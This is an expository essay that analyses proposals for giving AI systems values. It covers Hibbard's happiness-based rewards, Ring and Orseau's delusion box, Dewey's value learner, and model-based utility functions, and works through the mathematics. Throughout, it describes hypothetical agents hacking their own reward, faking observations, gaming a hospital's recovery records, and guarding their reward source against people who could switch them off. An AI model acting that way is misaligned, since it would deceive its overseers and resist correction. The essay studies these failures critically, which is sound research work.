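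The bargain extends the reward from humans to every intelligent mind, which creates a new version of the mannequin problem. A machine could create huge numbers of minds that are very easy to satisfy. These would be real minds, so even a perfect recognizer would count them. Adding them would raise the total satisfaction, and usually the average too.

### Life satisfaction and human consensus

Hibbard asked for life satisfaction instead of euphoria to stop machines from drugging people or pandering to them. He cited a 2001 review by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, which distinguishes well-being as pleasure from well-being as a life that goes well. Together with heavy weight on the long term, this requirement addresses pleasures that harm people later, but a machine that permanently changed what satisfies people would still meet both requirements.

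Hibbard rejected complex formulas for well-being because he thought that letting each person express it through their own happiness best respects human freedom. His next requirement weakens this reason. Machines must classify emotions according to the general human consensus, and keep relearning as people and other minds change. Suppose a man with an electrode in his brain insists that he is satisfied and most people disagree. In his reply to Powell, Hibbard sides with the majority, so the man no longer decides what his own well-being is. This may be right in the case of electrodes, but it would be much less attractive if the majority merely disapproved of somebody's religion or way of life.

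Relearning prevents the failure Hibbard had in mind, in which an old recognizer does not recognize new kinds of people. It works only while the consensus remains independent of the machine. Hibbard had warned in 2002 of a mind able to manipulate society. Such a mind could change the consensus far more easily than ordinary people could notice the change.

### Extra weight on unhappiness

Hibbard turned his 2001 model of a mother's love into a rule that machines must give unhappiness more weight than happiness. He claimed the rule would also prevent a majority from oppressing a minority.

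How much protection this gives depends on how heavily unhappiness is weighted. If happiness is measured from −10 to 10, oppressing one person might lower his happiness from 0 to −10 while raising everybody else's by 0.1. With 1,000 others, the gains total 100, so a machine that adds up happiness will refuse only if a point of unhappiness counts more than ten times as much as a point of happiness. With a million others, it must count more than 10,000 times as much, so any fixed weight fails once the majority is large enough.

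Hibbard's claim about the tyranny of the majority fits a stricter rule he had proposed in 2005, that machines should maximize the happiness of the least happy people. He was following the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people ignorant of their own position in society would choose to help those worst off. Under this rule, no gain to the majority can justify making someone one of the least happy. But Hibbard saw that a machine could spend all its efforts on one inconsolable person. By 2008 he had gone back to the weaker rule of his 2004 paper, yet he repeated the 2005 sentence about the tyranny of the majority almost word for word. He returned to favoring the worst off in a later formula.

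### Counting the dead

To solve the problem with averages that he had pointed out in 2001, Hibbard kept counting people after death, at the maximally unhappy value, so that killing somebody can never improve the score. But death changes nothing for a person who is already at the lowest value. The machine would lose only the chance to help them later, and the rule exists precisely for people who seem beyond help. The rule also strongly rewards the machine for keeping people alive against their will. Hibbard had acknowledged in 2005 that euthanasia was a matter for political debate.

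The rule could also make the machine prefer that some people never be born. Suppose a person counts as +5 a year for 80 years of life and −10 a year forever after death. With a discount factor of 0.98 per year, the life adds about 101 to the machine's total. With 0.99, which gives more weight to the long term, as Hibbard wanted, it subtracts about 171. The problem would go away if the machine could keep people alive indefinitely, as Hibbard hoped.

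Averaging, which he had suggested in 2006, can have the opposite effect. Ten living people at +6 and ten dead people at −10 have an average of −2. Adding ten people at +1 raises the average to −1, so the machine has a reason to increase the population, which his third condition was supposed to rule out. The 2008 paper doesn't specify how to combine the happiness of many minds, so we can't tell which of these effects the design would have.

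### A limit on computing power

The last requirement is meant to stop a machine from taking resources from people to improve its predictions. Hibbard had considered this motive harmless in 2002, but from 2005 he treated it as a danger. He wanted a rule that a machine may increase its computing resources only when its model predicts that better accuracy will increase the net happiness of others.

A machine built to the 2004 paper's design would follow the rule anyway, because that paper had already made human happiness the only reward for outward behavior and confined predictive accuracy to internal learning. The rule is useful for a machine whose prediction processes could otherwise gather resources for their own sake. But it relies on the machine's own model to decide whether the model needs improving, and a poor model is likely to get this wrong. It also covers only computing power, while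 a machine could take energy, money or political influence because they help it make people happy.

### What the 2008 paper leaves out

Hibbard gave no equations in the paper. His 2005 list of what a reinforcement learner needs included senses, but the 2008 list leaves them out, so it has no entry for the cameras, microphones and recognizer the machine uses to tell whether people are happy. He never considered that the machine could raise its reward by feeding itself false images of satisfied people, without changing anybody's life.

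Hibbard discussed machines that change people, and mostly approved. He expected superintelligent minds to advise ordinary humans to resist their fear and hatred of strangers, since this would promote general happiness. But a machine with the same motive would also have reason to use surgery or propaganda if these made people more satisfied, and none of the five requirements distinguishes these methods from advice.

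Hibbard agreed with Ray Kurzweil that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures designed by a lesser one. He believed his approach avoided this problem because a machine with the right values wouldn't try to get around such measures. That would be true if the machine valued people's lives going well, but the machine he described earns its reward from a classification of what it observes, so finding another way to produce that classification would serve its values.

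### The turn to formal methods

Hibbard knew of Marcus Hutter's mathematical approach before he used it. In his 2006 reply to Yudkowsky, he cited a paper by Shane Legg and Hutter to show that respected researchers also use reinforcement learning as a framework, and he mentioned the same paper in one sentence of the 2008 article. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, extracted their common features and turned them into one formula that applies to any machine.

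Hibbard's own work in this area began in March 2008 with a game between two programs. One tries to predict the other's next symbol, 0 or 1, and the other tries to avoid being predicted. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* he proved that a program with enough computing power to simulate every possible opponent eventually wins every round. The program keeps a list of the opponents that fit the game so far and copies its prediction from the first one. Each wrong candidate can cause only a limited number of mistakes before the program eliminates it. He also ran experiments with simple programs that gained memory when they won and lost it when they lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the memory.

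The ethical lesson Hibbard drew was that AI threatened to give a small group of humans control through financial markets, politics and war. He also sided with Legg against Yudkowsky on whether an AI could be proved friendly. Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had answered that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard replied that intentions also exist in physical hardware. This rules out an absolute guarantee, but engineers could still prove something useful by assuming that the hardware works.

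A year later, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard wrote out Legg and Hutter's model in full. At each step i the agent sends an action aᵢ to its environment and receives an observation oᵢ and a reward rᵢ between 0 and 1. The agent's value in an environment μ is the reward it can expect over time:

V(μ) = expected value of (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …)

The weights w add up to 1 and usually shrink with time, like the discount factors above. The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over all the environments that a computer program can produce:

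Intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. An environment that needs a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth. Hibbard proved that the result depends heavily on the idealized computer that runs these programs. For any environment, he could construct a computer on which the one-bit program "1" produces it. That environment then has a weight of 1/2, and he could make the combined weight of all the others as small as he liked.

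This formula counts reward however the agent gets it. If an environment let an agent set its own reward to 1 at every step, the agent could earn the highest possible value there that way. Hibbard's criticisms at the time concerned only how to measure intelligence. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), he objected that easy environments count for more than hard ones and that agents get no time to learn before scoring begins. He mentioned AIXI there only in passing. He proposed ranking agents instead by the hardest set of opponents they could learn to predict in his 2008 game.

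Hibbard's other paper at the same August 2011 conference, *Societies of Intelligent Agents*, includes both lines of work. It defines agents that receive rewards and trade them for information, and suggests that a free market in intelligence would make some agents vastly more intelligent than others. At the end, Hibbard again recommends licensing minds more intelligent than humans only if their values are altruistic, and cites his 2008 article for the standards. But he doesn't write those values as a reward or a utility function, although he gives equations for agents and rewards earlier in the paper. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, the dated list of writings on his website, the word "wireheading" first appears in the May 2012 entry, beside the paper on model-based utility functions.

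## Why would a reward-maximizing agent deceive itself?

A reward-maximizing agent would deceive itself because its reward is part of what it observes. If it can alter its own observations, it can give itself the highest possible reward at every step, whatever is happening in the world. Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out this argument mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and applied it to three other kinds of agent.

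Mark Ring, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, of AgroParisTech in Paris, published the paper at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) held in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. According to the conference's *Prizes* page, they won the $1,000 theory prize for this paper and a companion paper on agents that modify themselves. Hibbard, who also had two papers in the proceedings, submitted his response to a journal on 1 September.

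### Actions, observations and beliefs

That response, Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the mathematics behind the argument. At each step t the agent sends an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, so the interaction history is:

h = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ)

The history h has length |h| = t. Adding an action a to h gives ha, and then adding an observation o gives hao.

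The agent doesn't know how its environment works. It considers every program q that could turn its actions into observations, and assigns each an initial belief ρ(q) that q is the true environment. A program fits a history h if it would have produced exactly the observations in h. The agent's belief in a history, ρ(h), is the sum of ρ(q) over all programs that fit h.

The agent uses these beliefs to predict. Suppose three programs still fit, and the agent's beliefs in them are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. After the agent's next action, the first would produce a 1 and the other two a 0. The agent therefore expects a 1 with probability 0.2/0.4, or one half. If it sees a 0, it drops the first program. In general, ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o after the history h and the action a.

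The agent's utility u(h) is between 0 and 1, and the function w discounts utility that comes later. Two equations then define the value v of histories and actions for an agent deciding at time t:

vₜ(h) = w(|h| − t) × u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × vₜ(hao)

The value of a history is its discounted utility plus the value of the best action the agent can take next. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each observation. Each value depends on the other, so the agent works backward from the last step that counts. If an action at that step gives utility 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, its value is 0.9, and the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to give 0.8. Once the agent knows the best final actions, it can evaluate the actions one step earlier, and so on back to the present.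 It then takes the action with the highest value.

### AIXI and the hard drugs comparison

AIXI is the best-known agent of this kind. Each of its observations includes a reward r between 0 and 1, and its utility is simply the latest reward. Its belief in a program is

ξ(q) = 2^(−|q|)

where |q| is the program's length in bits, so short programs count for more, as in Legg and Hutter's intelligence formula. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi).

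In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Because no computer can run AIXI, he also designed a version that considers only programs up to length l and computing time t. This version needs time of the order t × 2ˡ, and for programs of 100 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

Hutter made reward part of the input because people would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to teach it right from wrong. He saw that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten these teachers instead. He wrote that, where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". But he thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term, and he compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs.

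The comparison assumes that hacking its reward would endanger the agent. For AIXI, survival matters only as a way of collecting more reward. If AIXI could give itself the maximum reward and still keep itself safe, Hutter's reason for expecting it to resist hacking would no longer apply.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau modeled this possibility by dividing the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world itself, which produces a true observation oᵉ. The delusion box is a function d that turns it into the observation the agent receives:

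o = d(oᵉ)

The agent chooses d. At every step, its action consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged. The box stands for any means by which an agent could change its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. For Hibbard's 2001 machine, it could be anything that inserts false pictures of happy people between the cameras and the recognizer.

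In the one-page note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) called the delusion box a precise analogy, for agents that receive rewards, to Olds and Milner's experiment. The box takes the place of the rat's lever. Other agents have no reward signal to raise, but he thought the box was a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents, which differ only in their utility and in which future steps they count.

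| Agent | Utility at each step | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | the latest reward | the next m steps, equally | yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show the goal reached, otherwise 0 | each step half as much as the one before | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally | yes |
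| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the agent rules out programs | only the step m steps ahead | not consistently |

The reward-maximizing agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Whether it does so depends on how likely it thinks it is that the box exists. Let P be this probability, and let r̄ be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, because it yields a reward of 1 whenever the box is real. Not using the box is worth at most

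P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would give it perfect rewards for honest work. The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than P × r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average of 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At P = 0.9, for example, the box is worth at least 0.90 and honest work at most 0.82. A higher average reward for honest work raises the threshold, but only to about 0.99 when r̄ is 0.99. An agent that is certain the box exists will choose it unless honest work earns a perfect reward.

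These figures favor honest work. If honest work also earned 0.8 in a world without a box, the threshold would be 0.8. Even that threshold depends on the agent earning nothing when it tries a box that isn't there. But the agent sends its ordinary action along with the program, so it might be able to keep working while it tries the box. It would then lose nothing by trying, and a small chance of success would be enough to make it try.

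The argument is weaker in explaining how the agent comes to believe in the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as necessary, and Hibbard likewise writes that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as the agent needs. But a reward-maximizer explores only when it expects exploring to bring more reward. Later in their paper, Ring and Orseau show that an agent can stop trying an action forever, using a proof technique that Orseau had applied to AIXI. An agent that stopped experimenting early might never find the box.

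Hibbard remarked that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau acknowledged this by presenting their results as "statements" with "arguments". The result for the reward-maximizer does follow once P is high enough. It holds for any beliefs ρ that make the box probable enough, so it doesn't depend on AIXI's preference for short programs.

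Despite its name, what Hibbard calls "self-delusion" doesn't require the agent to believe anything false. The agent's history includes the program it sent to the box, so it can work out exactly where its reward comes from. It also has no reason to falsify anything except the reward, and can still observe the rest of the world accurately.

### Agents without a reward signal

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't solve the problem, because the goal-seeking agent checks its goal against its observations alone. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose honest work takes 10 steps, while faking the necessary observations takes 3 and works with probability P. Honest success is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and the attempt to fake it is worth P × 2⁻³, so the agent prefers faking when P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. This threshold falls as the honest work takes longer.

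The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations predictable. It makes about log₂(1/ρ(q)) mistakes before it has learned its environment, where ρ(q) is its initial belief in the true program q, because each mistake removes at least half of its remaining belief. If its initial belief in the true program is one in a million, it will make about 20 mistakes. It needs fewer to become convinced that some box exists, because many different programs include one and the agent's beliefs in those programs add up. It can then set the box to produce endless zeros and predict every one correctly.

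Both agents have to replace what they observe with observations they produce themselves, so they become blind to their environment. Ring and Orseau thought this made them more like human drug users than the reward-maximizer is, since it can still reason and take in information.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many programs as it can. The box doesn't help, because the agent wrote the box's program itself and learns nothing about the inner environment from the output, however random it looks. The agent must observe the real world to find out which of the many possible worlds with a box it lives in.

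This result is less secure than the one for the reward-maximizer, because the argument covers only a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. Ring and Orseau expected the learning version to behave similarly, and concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an AGI. That is hard to accept as advice about safety, because an agent that wants only to learn has no reason to prefer a cure to an epidemic if it would learn as much from either. Hibbard set this agent aside because its utility function is too specialized, and looked for a method that would work for agents with many purposes.

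### Protecting the box

The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper suggests that a machine that spends its time giving itself rewards would not be harmless. They let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. An agent that already receives a reward of 1 at every step can't improve on that, but it can lose that reward if something changes its code.

Ring and Orseau worked through a simple case in which the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets the delusion box's output to 0. The best reward-maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Because it falsifies only its reward, it still sees any danger coming, so it can delude itself and survive. Hutter had expected concern for survival to keep AIXI from hacking its reward, but in this model the hacked reward gives the agent a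 reason to survive.

The equivalence is exact only under these special conditions, but Ring and Orseau thought real agents could behave in much the same way. They expected a goal-seeking agent either to pursue its goal in the world or to make itself safe first, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. People who can switch a machine off would be an obvious threat to it. An intelligent machine in the position of Olds's hungry rat, which ignored its food for the lever, would have good reason to defend the lever.

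### Dewey's argument and his remedy

Daniel Dewey, of the Singularity Institute, raised a separate problem at the same conference. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which very intelligent machines repeatedly improve themselves. After that, the satisfaction of human values would depend on the machines' goals. Reinforcement learning can produce only agents that aim to maximize expected reward. People have other goals, so Dewey expected such machines to "often work at cross-purposes to us".

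As Hibbard summarizes the argument, reward-maximizing agents will alter their environment to get rewards whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. Suppose a hospital rewards a machine whenever a doctor records that a patient has recovered from an infection. With a delusion box, the machine would show itself records that don't exist, but it could also earn rewards without one by spreading a mild infection and then curing it. The doctors' records would be accurate and the machine would observe them correctly, but the hospital would be worse off.

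Dewey's remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function. His "value learner" has a pool of possible utility functions, and the designers tell it what counts as evidence for each. It then tries to maximize an average over the pool:

Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summed over all the functions U in the pool

Here P(U | h) is the probability, given the history, that U is the right function. For example, a cleaning robot might assign a 70% probability to its owner wanting all loose papers thrown out and 30% to the owner wanting to keep them. Throwing them out scores 1 if the owner wants them gone and 0 if the owner wants to keep them, for a weighted average of 0.70. Stacking them neatly might score 0.8 and 1, for an average of 0.86, so the robot stacks them. If the owner later asks for an old letter, the robot raises the probability that the owner wants to keep papers.

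Learning a utility function from evidence improves on a fixed reward because the agent treats what people do as information about what they want. An agent that values only its owner's approval would have no such reason to ask whether that approval reflects what the owner wants. But the designers still have to write the rule for what counts as evidence. If they count a smile, they must define a smile, and Yudkowsky's objection applies again. The agent might also gain by influencing the evidence so that it favors a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

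### How this differs from Yudkowsky's objection

The delusion box is a problem even if the designers reward the right thing and the machine learns the right category from their examples. A recognizer that classified every face exactly as people do would still give a high score to a false picture identical to a real one. But protecting the inputs wouldn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because a machine that never tampered with its cameras could still fill the galaxy with smiley faces if its recognizer accepted them.

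Dewey's argument is closer to Yudkowsky's. A machine that wires people's faces into permanent smiles is altering its environment to get reward. Dewey also cites the 2008 chapter in which Yudkowsky criticized Hibbard. Ring and Orseau build on Hutter's work and cite neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard.

Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) appeared in the same volume, according to the *AGI 2011* contents list in the computer science bibliography dblp. It cites Hibbard's 2001 column and recommends that an AI learn and inherit human values in detail. Yet Hibbard's response, which proposes computing utility from a learned model of the environment, opens by crediting Orseau, Ring and Dewey with describing the problems. It thanks Orseau for helpful discussions and cites Yudkowsky only for a 2004 proposal about what a superintelligent machine should aim for.

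## How does computing utility from a learned model remove the motive for self-delusion?

An agent that computes its utility from a learned model gains nothing by falsifying its observations. Its utility depends on the state of the world according to the model, and a good model includes the fact that the observations are false. The agent may also lose utility, because it can't act well on a world it can't observe. Hibbard proposed this approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), in response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

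Hibbard took the idea from how he thought about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged it from his mental picture of them, not from what he could see at that moment. If he watched a movie that evening, the events on screen would change only his model of a make-believe world. In 2003 he had told Yudkowsky that he would never replace his wife with a doll and a tape recording. The 2012 design applies the same principle to a machine, which uses observations only as evidence about the world.

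### Choosing a model and computing utility from it

Ring and Orseau's agents keep every program that fits their history, while Hibbard's agent picks one. His programs can include chance, so a single program can describe a partly random world. In his examples they are dynamic Bayesian networks, which are lists of variables with a rule for computing each variable's next value.

Given a history h, the agent chooses the program

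λ(h) = the program q that maximizes P(h | q) × ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in h in response to the actions in h. The agent's initial belief in q is ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|), as in AIXI. By Bayes' theorem, the program with the highest product P(h | q)ρ(q) is the most probable one given the history h.

Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability P(h | q) of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A rival program that outputs 1 and 0 equally often gives them a probability of 0.125. If the rival is three bits shorter, the agent initially considers it eight times as probable, so after these three observations it chooses the rival as its model. After 100 observations, 80 of them ones, the first program is about 29 million times as probable as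 the rival, even with the penalty for its extra length, so the agent switches to it.

The chosen program, q₀, has internal states that the agent never sees. Let z be one possible history of these states, and let U(h, z) be the utility of the observed and hidden histories together. The agent averages over the hidden histories:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × U(h, z), summed over all z

For example, utility might be 1 when a dog is in the kitchen and 0 when it is out on the road. If the model gives a probability of 0.95 that the dog is in the kitchen, the utility is 0.95. Suppose the agent considers playing itself a video of the dog in the kitchen. A utility function based only on observations would give the video a high utility. In Hibbard's design, the history includes the action of starting the video, and the learned model predicts that the video will look the same wherever the dog is. The probability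 stays at 0.95, so playing the video doesn't increase the agent's utility.

This is why Hibbard insists that utility depend on actions as well as observations. In Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, it depended only on observations. Hibbard points out that their arguments would still apply to an agent that used a single stochastic program, so the new way of choosing a model isn't what solves the problem.

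The 2012 equations are ambiguous because they use h both for the history that produced the model and for the future histories the agent is considering. If the agent judged each future by the model it would hold by then, it might feed itself observations that would lead it to learn a more favorable model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) removes the ambiguity with a utility function of two arguments, u(hₘ, h). The agent learns the model from hₘ, its history up to time m, and uses that model to evaluate every later history h.

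Nobody knows an algorithm that finds λ(h) exactly. Hibbard suggests searching only programs up to a certain length, or using existing learning algorithms that find a good model but not always the best one. He proves that a computer can then calculate the utility in finite time, if the rest of the utility function also takes finite time to calculate.

### Learning first and matching afterwards

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has a model. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a training utility function that makes it explore and learn until step M. The agent then switches to its mature utility function, which it computes from the model. The designers can choose M from experience with similar environments, or the agent can choose it by checking how well its model predicts. In a changing world, the agent could alternate between the two functions after step M.

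Training has its own risks. In 2015 Hibbard suggested using the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function during training, but he acknowledges in the same chapter that knowledge-seeking agents are prone to "unintended instrumental actions". These are harmful steps, such as seizing resources, that an agent takes because they serve its utility function. Until step M, such an agent would have no motive to look after anybody.

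What designers can put in the mature utility function depends on how much they know about the environment in advance, and Hibbard distinguished three cases. If they know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model and the utility function themselves. If they know nothing about it, they can't write a model-based utility function at all, and Hibbard doubted that any other kind would do better. He argued that even using rewards requires some knowledge, because designers who can rely on the environment to reward the right behavior already know something important about it.

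The physical world falls between these cases. It is too complex to program, but designers know that it contains people, buildings and businesses. Hibbard proposes that they write specifications, which are descriptions that the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. A specification can consist of text, pictures, sounds, tables or mathematics. To base an agent's utility on the health of a man called John Smith, the designers might supply his name, his address and recordings of him. The agent would search its model for the person who fits this description and for whatever represents his health. Hibbard's other examples include inflation, crop yields, a company's debts and human happiness.

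Hibbard doesn't say how matching would work. He assumes the utility function includes an algorithm for it, and points to research on recognizing people and objects. If a specification matches nothing, the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match.

### A variable the agent never sees

The world of Hibbard's first example has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either true or false. At every step they change as follows:

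- s becomes "r xor v", which is true when exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step. With probability 0.01, chance reverses the result.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent's actions do not affect the three environment variables, s, r and v. The agent observes s and v but never r. It can also turn on a delusion box, which replaces what it observes with two values it chooses. At each step it makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals r, "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

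The agent first has to discover that r exists. As long as chance doesn't intervene, its observations repeat every seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | true | false | true | true | true | false | false |
| v | false | false | true | false | true | true | true |

Steps 1 and 4 look the same, but different observations follow them, so there must be at least one variable besides the two visible ones. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if nothing had interrupted it, so the agent learns that the world continues behind the box. Hibbard wrote a program to check 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He concludes that a long enough training period will very probably lead the agent to the right model. A coincidence could still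 mislead it, for example if the chance reversals occurred mostly when it took a certain action.

The specification now matches r. Because r copies the previous value of s, an agent that saw s at the last step knows r for certain and earns a utility of 1. The cost of not looking follows from the rules. The previous r is the value of s from two steps ago, and the previous v is the value of s from three steps ago, so

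sₜ = sₜ₋₂ xor sₜ₋₃, which chance reverses with probability 0.01

Suppose that the agent watches up to step 0 and then turns on the box. After one blind step it needs s₁, which depends on s₋₁ and s₋₂. It saw both, so only a reversal at step 1 could mislead it, and its certainty about r falls from 1 to 0.99. After two blind steps it needs s₂, which depends on s₀ and s₋₁, so the figure is still 0.99. After three it needs s₃, which depends on s₀ and on s₁, which it didn't see. Now a reversal at step 1 or step 3 could mislead it. It guesses correctly if neither happened or if both did, because two reversals cancel out:

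0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802

If n reversals could affect the answer, the guess is right with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2. Every 7 blind steps add 4 to n, so the probability is about 0.72 after 70 blind steps and approaches chance, 0.5, as the steps continue.

The agent gains nothing from using the box, because the values it shows itself don't appear in its utility function. It therefore leaves the box off, as Hibbard says, although it would lose only 0.01 by taking a single blind step. In 2015 Hibbard gave 0.99 as the accuracy of an agent that always watches, but by his own equations that is the accuracy after one blind step, and an agent that always watches is certain.

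### A variable the agent can see

In the second example, the utility function refers to something the agent observes directly. The variable s keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value, while two hidden variables count the steps. The agent sees s unless it turns on the box, in which case it sees a value it has chosen. Its utility is 1 when the guess it made at the previous step equals the current value of s.

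An agent that watches can guess correctly on three steps out of four, because s stays the same. On the remaining step it has an even chance. Its average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

If it keeps the box on, it has an even chance at every step and averages 0.5.

Hibbard's figure of 0.875 depends on the agent seeing the current value before it guesses the next one. In his general framework, the agent acts first at each step and observes afterwards, so it would have to guess two steps ahead. It would then be certain on only two of every four steps and average 0.75, still better than 0.5.

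Hibbard's utility function is 1 when the agent's previous guess equals s itself, "the environment variable that is observed", so an agent that turns on the box and shows itself its own previous guess scores only 0.5. If the function instead compared the guess with what the agent *observes*, the agent could use the box this way to score 1 at every step, more than it would score without the box.

In this example, the agent has a reason not to blind itself permanently, but no reason to look more than once every four steps. It can use its model of the clock to predict when a new value is due, so it can look only then, leave the box on for the other three steps, and still earn the full 0.875.

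### How far do the examples generalize?

Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents. He also admits that his argument fails in a deterministic world. If the first example had no random events, an agent that had learned the cycle could predict r forever without looking. It would have no reason to use the box, but any small saving, such as the power its camera uses, would make it stop observing. In 2015 Hibbard replied that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly.

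That reply ensures that the agent will remain uncertain, but not that it will want to reduce its uncertainty. Hibbard's general explanation is that agents maximize utility by sharpening the probabilities of hidden states, which requires them to keep observing. This is true in his examples, where utility rewards a correct guess, but not for every utility function. For example, if utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 when he isn't, an agent that believes he is healthy with probability 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.7. If it checks, its utility becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, which is still 0.7 on average.

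Checking raises the agent's expected utility only if the agent can act on the result. Suppose it has a medicine that cures 80% of sick people but makes healthy people ill. If it checks first and treats John Smith only when he is ill, its expected utility rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. An agent that couldn't help him either way would have no reason to check. Powerful machines with many options would usually benefit from accurate information, so this weakness matters less for them. The other half of Hibbard's argument applies whether or not checking is useful. False observations can't raise the agent's utility if its model identifies them as false.

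Hibbard also left actions that change the world out of both examples to keep the mathematics simple. The examples therefore can't test Dewey's concern about agents that alter their environment to score well. For instance, an agent whose utility depends on John Smith's health might lock him in a room with a treadmill. The agent would still observe him accurately, and he might well be healthy.

### The comparison with addictive drugs

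In his note of April 2013, Hibbard explained why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his relations with his wife and others close to him. He judges that future by what he values now, so he refuses the drug. This reason is stronger than the concern for survival in Hutter's comparison with hard drugs, because it would apply even to a drug that was safe for the user and only made him neglect his wife.

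The analogy with drugs is looser than Hibbard suggests. A delusion box changes what an agent observes, whereas a drug mainly changes what a person wants. To refuse the drug, an agent must judge changes to its motives by its present motives, but the agents in the two examples cannot change their motives. Hibbard's 2012 paper covers the rewriting of utility functions separately. Many people also become addicts despite knowing what addiction will do to them. Their brains have a reward system that can override their considered judgement, which an agent with only a model-based utility function wouldn't have. The comparison explains the behavior Hibbard wanted, but it is weak evidence that a machine would behave this way.

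### Does the classification problem come back?

Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument was about a recognizer that accepts the wrong things. Hibbard's design still needs a recognizer, but the recognizer now works on the learned model instead of the camera's pictures. If the specification of happiness is a set of photographs of smiling people, several structures in the model could fit it, including people's feelings, the shapes of their faces and patterns on the camera's sensor. In Hibbard's examples, though, only one variable fits each description. He admits that a specification may match nothing or more than one thing, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

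Matching should be easier in one way than the task of the 2001 recognizer, which had to divide all possible images into smiles and everything else. A learned model has already divided the world into objects and properties, so the specification only has to pick out the right one, and a few clues may be enough. But Hibbard's protection against self-delusion depends on the match being correct. If "happiness" is matched to the pattern on the camera's sensor, the agent has a reason to fake that pattern, as a reward-maximizer would.

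*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which discusses Hibbard's proposal under the name "belief-based rewards", comes to the same conclusion. The proposal works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may seek out beliefs that the function interprets incorrectly. For example, if the world can be in state 1 or state 2, one model might store 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behavior if the agent switched to the second. The proposal also requires that the agent's observations sometimes show how a task is going, because otherwise its beliefs can't track the task.

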